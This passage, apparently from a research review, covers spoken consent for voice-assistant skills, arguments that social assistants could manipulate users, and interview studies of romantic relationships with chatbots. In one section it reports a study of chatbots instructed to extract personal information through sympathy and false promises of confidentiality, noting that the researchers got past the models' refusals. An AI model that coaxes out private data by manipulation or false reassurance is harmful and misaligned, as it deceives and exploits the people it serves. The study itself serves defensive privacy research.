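It is also unclear who is speaking. Ride Hailer's reason for wanting the data and Amazon's official question come in the same voice, so Morgan could easily think that Amazon endorses both. A dishonest skill could also imitate the official question. This presumably wouldn't give the skill access to the data Amazon holds, but it could make people more willing to say their details aloud. The problem is worse for people like those Abdi and colleagues interviewed, because people who don't know that outside developers exist can't knowingly agree to share data with them.

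Alexa may not recognise who is speaking either, so a visitor or a child could say "I approve". Amazon's extra checks partly solve this. Alexa sends a one-time password to the user's phone for sensitive details such as a full name, and it can direct people to the app if it doesn't recognise their voice. But only two of the ten Amazon users in the 2019 interviews had set up voice recognition, and one Google user estimated that it worked about 70% of the time.

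### What eight experts would change

In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) used a Delphi study to find out what better spoken consent would involve. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' anonymous replies. Eight experts from universities, industry and policy rated 41 statements from 1 to 5 for relevance to consent, ease of putting into practice and usability. The statements came from the GDPR, earlier research and guidelines on research ethics. In the second round, the experts reconsidered the statements that had divided them most. The researchers then asked each expert follow-up questions.

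Seven requirements scored highly on all three measures in the first round:

- Alexa should tell users how to withdraw consent.
- The consent request should sound clearly different from the skill, for example by using another voice.
- Users should have to make a clear statement of agreement.
- Users should be able to revoke a skill's access by voice.
- The request should mention whether the data will be used for tracking.
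- Every skill that uses spoken consent should have a privacy policy.
- The platform should regularly check that links to these policies work.

The experts barely commented on these statements, which suggests that they found them obvious. But the test for agreement was lenient. The researchers counted a statement as agreed even if the middle half of its ratings spread over two points on a five-point scale, yet they treated the same spread as disagreement when they chose statements for round two.

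In Amazon's Ride Hailer example, "I approve" meets the requirement for a clear statement, but the dialogue doesn't use a separate voice or mention withdrawal or tracking. Most of this would be easy to add, but Seymour and colleagues warned in 2022 that people might take a second voice for a second assistant, because they respond to voices socially.

The experts disagreed about whether Alexa should ask for consent at all. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. A taxi firm needs to know where to collect Morgan, so it would probably rely on its contract with the customer. In that case, "Do you give permission?" misleads Morgan, because the firm could have a legal right to the data without consent. But some experts thought giving people a choice could still be good ethical practice where the law doesn't require it.

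The experts were also divided on metaphors, which resemble the analogies that Seymour and Such recommend. A privacy consultant first called them unnecessary, then accepted that they might help, but worried that companies would use them "to obscure the truth, rather than reveal it". The experts showed little enthusiasm for regularly asking users to renew their consent, because they expected people to get tired of the question and stop paying attention. This counts against the researchers' own suggestion in 2022 that assistants check in with users weeks or months later.

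General rules were more popular. Morgan could decide once that transport skills may use their location, and Alexa would then stop asking. But under the GDPR, people must know when they consent who will use their data and for what purpose, and they can't know this for a skill they haven't yet opened.

From these discussions, Seymour and colleagues drew six recommendations:

1. Ask for consent only when consent is the legal ground, and otherwise just tell people which data the skill will use.
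2. Make clear at the start when a skill won't work without the data.
3. Use social norms about acceptable data sharing to reduce the number of decisions.
4. Give third parties, perhaps consumer groups, more scope to consent on users' behalf.
5. Let people withdraw consent by voice.
6. Hold platforms such as Amazon accountable for the skills they host.

The recommendations on social norms and third parties would give users fewer decisions, which might suit people who would otherwise approve everything. But users would then depend on whoever set the rules, and Seymour and colleagues point out that platforms have a conflict of interest. The researchers left users' own views for future work, so their study can't show whether any of these changes would help people understand what they are agreeing to.

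There is more evidence for holding platforms accountable. Amazon controls how skills ask for consent and where their privacy policies appear, but it leaves legal responsibility for the data to developers. In 2021, more than a third of the skills that collected personal data had missing or inadequate privacy policies. Researchers had reported 246 skills with problematic data practices to Amazon, and about 40% still had problems a year later.

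## Could an assistant that seems social manipulate its users?

When a skill asks for permission, Morgan learns that somebody wants their data, but a friendly conversation can draw out the same information without a formal request. Manipulation means steering what people do or disclose through social or emotional responses that they don't notice or wouldn't endorse. Such and his colleagues have shown that a chatbot instructed to extract personal information can get people to reveal it. They haven't tested commercial voice assistants in this way, so the worry about Alexa and its rivals still depends largely on an argument from 2021.

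### The argument from 2021

Seymour and Van Kleek made the argument when they discussed their survey of voice assistant owners. It has four steps:

1. People respond socially to a device that talks, even when they know it is a machine.
2. People disclose more about themselves as a relationship gets closer.
3. The companies that make voice assistants rely on collecting personal data.
4. These companies therefore have an incentive to make their assistants more and more social.

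Experiments from the research on computers as social actors supported the claim about social responses. The link between closeness and disclosure was well established for relationships between people. For computers, Seymour and Van Kleek cite Moon and Nass, who found that people return a confidence even when it comes from a machine. But Seymour and Van Kleek's own survey didn't record what people told Alexa, so it can't show that owners who felt closer to it disclosed more.

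They offer no evidence that vendors rely on personal data, though this is plausible for companies that also sell advertising. The conclusion about incentives is an inference, and it holds only if a friendlier assistant gets people to disclose more. Vendors also have an innocent reason to add jokes and small talk, since people enjoy them. They have a reason to hold back too, because people who find an assistant "too human" expect abilities it doesn't have and end up dissatisfied, according to the later review of ethical concerns by Seymour and colleagues.

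Seymour and Van Kleek worry about manipulation as well as disclosure. People manipulate each other with charm, childish behaviour or the silent treatment, and a social robot could conceivably do the same. Their example is Jibo, a home robot that announced the end of its own online services. It told owners, "I've really enjoyed our time together", and thanked them for having it around. It added that someday, when everyone had a far more advanced robot at home, "you can tell yours that I said hello."

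The farewell was not manipulation in the sense above, because it didn't steer anyone towards anything. As Seymour and Van Kleek acknowledge, Jibo wasn't selling anything. But if Jibo had told owners that a monthly subscription would keep the servers running, some would probably have paid because they felt sorry for the robot. Seymour and Van Kleek imagine a robot that withholds affection until its owner buys something, or rewards a purchase with warmth. They admit this sounds slightly strange, and they had no case of a company doing it.

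People's social responses to an assistant could also help them through a stressful situation or make learning more engaging, which Such and colleagues call "a genuine social good". They don't oppose social design in itself, but they want designers to recognise when it is wrong to trigger these responses, and society to decide how far products may exploit them.

### What researchers had studied

The 2023 review by Seymour and colleagues shows how little research there was on part of this problem. They searched four databases in autumn 2021, found 1,230 papers, added 22 they already knew about and kept 117. They sorted these by main concern into nine groups: privacy, social interaction, accessibility, social order in the home, the performance of gender, accountability, conflicts of interest, misinformation and transparency.

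Privacy was the most common concern, followed by social interaction. The last four concerns on the list were misinformation, with three papers, and accountability, conflicts of interest and transparency, with one each.

This gap is important because the manipulation argument combines social interaction with conflicts of interest. Many researchers had asked whether people treat Alexa like a person, but hardly any had asked what happens when an assistant that seems human works for a company with its own interests. The one paper on conflicts of interest discussed assistants that appear to act for the user while favouring services that benefit the vendor. In Morgan's case, an assistant with a cheerful voice might recommend coffee from the vendor's own shop.

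The gap may be somewhat smaller than the count suggests. A paper that Seymour and colleagues classified under privacy could also discuss conflicts of interest. Their search terms included "autonomy" and "conflict of interest" but not "manipulation" or "persuasion", so they may have missed relevant studies.

The papers on social interaction suggest that people's responses to assistants vary from moment to moment. In one study, children took an assistant's compliments as real, not as part of a game. In another, children kept human partners informed about a shared task but saw that voice assistants "do not care much about progress talk". Adults treated an assistant as a person during small talk and as an object at other times. If responses do vary this way, an assistant would have more influence in some conversations than in others, and an owner's general view of Alexa would poorly predict how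 they respond in a particular conversation.

Most of this evidence comes from a few rich countries. Of the 85 papers with human participants, 94% drew solely or mostly on people in North America and Europe, and 47 drew mainly on people in the United States. None included participants living in China, which has well-known voice assistants of its own. Seymour and colleagues say their own earlier studies have the same bias. This limits any general claim about manipulation, because people in different cultures may respond differently to a friendly machine.

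### Would understanding the machine help?

Seymour and Van Kleek suggest two remedies. Society could limit what social robots are allowed to do, for example by keeping them away from money. Designers could also make it clearer how a device works, which Seymour and Van Kleek expect to reduce social engagement and give people more accurate mental models.

Seymour and colleagues are more doubtful that making assistants' workings plainer would help. They write that it is "not clear" that widespread understanding would counteract the tendency to treat assistants as people. They see social responses as partly habitual, and they cite evidence that people often go on personifying assistants after learning more about them. The experiment on explanations also found no noticeable effect of understanding on anthropomorphism, though it was a weak test.

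When Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that makes phone calls in a convincing human voice, many people demanded that Google make sure nobody mistook it for a person. Seymour and Van Kleek reply in their 2021 paper that knowing you are talking to a computer isn't enough to stop you responding socially. Knowing how the computer works seems unlikely to be much more effective.

But an explanation could help even if people still respond to the assistant socially. Morgan might keep saying "please" to the speaker but refuse to give a phone number after learning that another company will receive it. Politeness towards a machine is mostly habit, but people can often stop and think before they disclose something. An explanation would help least when the conversation flows smoothly and gives them no reason to stop.

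Limiting what an assistant can do doesn't require people to change how they respond to it. If it can't take payments, Morgan can't buy something through it on the spot, however friendly it seems. Seymour and colleagues found that many people had already switched off voice purchasing because they worried about other people using the device. But Morgan would lose a convenient way to order coffee, and a ban on payments wouldn't affect what Morgan discloses to the assistant.

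Seymour and colleagues think users can't verify a vendor's promises, so they expect effective privacy solutions to involve processing speech on the device, open-source software or separate equipment that limits what the assistant can collect. These measures would also weaken the incentive described in the 2021 argument, since a vendor that never receives the conversation gains no data from making it longer or more intimate.

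### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a conversational system can get people to disclose more than they otherwise would. The researchers analysed data from 502 of the 600 people who completed the study, excluding those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout.

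Each participant chatted by text with one of 12 chatbots, which the researchers assigned at random. The 12 combined three language models with four ways of behaving. One version was an ordinary chatbot, and the other three had instructions to collect personal information:

- The direct version asked for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit version dealt with the user's request and then asked.
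- The reciprocal version did the same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

Participants could talk about whatever they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data.

Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. One researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with the software's (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). Participants also rated the chatbot for privacy risk and trust, and reported whether they had given false information.

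| Version | Personal details collected | Participants' view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Close to none | Low risk |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Riskier than the ordinary and reciprocal versions, and less trusted than both |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Riskier than the ordinary and reciprocal versions, and less trusted than the ordinary one |
| Reciprocal | More than ordinary, less than the other two | The least risky of the three malicious versions, with no significant difference in trust from the ordinary one |

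People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health conditions. Zhan and colleagues also tried a plain form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people filled in any of it, whereas more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something.

The researchers had expected the user-benefit version to collect the most, but it did no better than the direct version. This may be because the direct chatbots often answered people's questions before asking their own, without being told to. Participants disliked both versions. One who wanted advice on changing jobs had to repeat the question after the chatbot asked for a name and age. Another, who talked to a direct version, said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct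 version and a fifth of those with the user-benefit version.

Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version. One person compared it to chatting with a friend on a messaging app, though a few found its stories about other people inauthentic.

### Was the sympathetic chatbot the most effective?

Zhan and colleagues describe the social strategy, used by the reciprocal version, as the most effective, although it collected fewer details than the other two malicious versions. Its advantage was that people seemed to tell it the truth. The researchers compared some participants' answers with details held by Prolific, the recruitment platform, and confirmed 40 cases of false information: 16 with the direct version, 17 with the user-benefit version, four with the reciprocal version and three with the ordinary one.

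The software counted false details along with true ones, so it is unclear which version collected the most true information. Zhan and colleagues describe the result more accurately when discussing limitations, writing that reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data".

The reciprocal version took the same basic approach as the user-benefit version but added social behaviour, so comparing these two is most useful for the 2021 argument. People disclosed fewer details to the reciprocal version, although the malicious versions asked for personal information about equally often. So a more social design doesn't necessarily lead people to disclose more. It may still suit a company better, because customers who feel comfortable are more likely to come back and less likely to lie.

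It is also unclear which part of the social behaviour made people less wary. The reciprocal chatbot's questions followed more naturally from the conversation, which could have reassured people even without any sympathy. The assurance of confidentiality, which would be a lie from a real attacker, could also have reassured them. A version that showed sympathy but didn't promise confidentiality would help to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of deception.

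The trial complicates the common advice to design assistants that build rapport with users. A few participants in the survey on health assistants wanted the compassion of a good doctor, but Zhan and colleagues call social AI a "double-edged sword", because the behaviour that builds a connection can also be used to exploit it.

Whether compassion is a good feature depends on what the assistant does with the answers. A kind manner might help a patient describe an embarrassing symptom that a health assistant needs to know about, but it might also get the patient to mention their salary, which the assistant doesn't need. Higher trust isn't an improvement in itself either, since users trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one while the reciprocal one was working against them.

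### What this means for voice assistants

Zhan and colleagues made the malicious chatbots easily, by changing only the instructions given to existing models. The models refused a plain request to collect personal information, but the researchers got around this without retraining them. The largest of the three models collected the most information. People thought its requests were excessive, but they didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller ones.

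The clearest danger therefore comes from outside developers. OpenAI's store had more than three million custom chatbots when the researchers wrote, and some could send users' words to other companies. The nearest equivalent on a smart speaker is a malicious skill, which would also benefit from speaking in the assistant's familiar voice.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the vendors. It shows what a chatbot can do when instructed, but not that Amazon or Google has given such instructions. The ordinary chatbot could converse just as freely but collected almost no personal information, so fluent conversation alone did not produce the effect. Amazon also has less need to coax a name or address out of Morgan, because it already has both.

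Participants also typed, and a voice might make them more open or more guarded. They had a conversation, whereas people mostly use voice assistants to play music, look things up and control other devices, which leaves little room for confiding. Each person had only one session, so the trial can't show whether people become more trusting over months or learn to recognise the tactics. It also didn't test whether a sympathetic chatbot can sell things, which was the other worry about robots like Jibo.

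Participants may have disclosed more because they trusted a university study. Zhan and colleagues reply that many participants gave false details even though Prolific already held the true ones, which suggests they were protecting themselves as they would elsewhere.

Zhan and colleagues don't want to leave protection to users, who can't weigh every question in a conversation. They recommend that companies audit the chatbots in their stores and that researchers develop alerts for people who are about to share something personal. Such alerts would have to judge whether a disclosure suits the situation, which is difficult because a reciprocal chatbot creates a situation in which confiding seems natural.

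### When people fall in love with a chatbot

*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), which Such co-wrote, is based on interviews with 17 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Only one had set out to find an AI partner, and most had started out of curiosity. All 17 said they became more open as they grew closer to the chatbot, a link between closeness and disclosure that the 2021 survey didn't measure. One woman hesitated to send a photo of herself, but sent it after the chatbot promised not to store it. Another participant stopped sending pictures of his face because his chatbot objected, so these systems don't always encourage disclosure.

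In UPV's *Romantic relationships with AI evolve in a similar way to human ones* (2026), a university press release from July, Such said that patterns like those between people often emerge: "intimacy, trust, emotional dependence or even a break-up". Seven of the 17 participants had been through a break-up. Some relationships ended without the user having any say, because a company updated its model or a character's creator withdrew it. Many participants wanted to keep their conversations afterwards, partly because they didn't think an AI could use them to cause harm, though the company that runs it may still hold a copy. The resemblance to human relationships comes partly from the method, because Ma and colleagues asked everyone about exploration, intimacy and dissolution, and asked those who had never broken up to imagine it. The participants were also volunteers, many of them active in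 online groups about AI partners, so the interviews can't show how often ordinary chatbot users become this attached.
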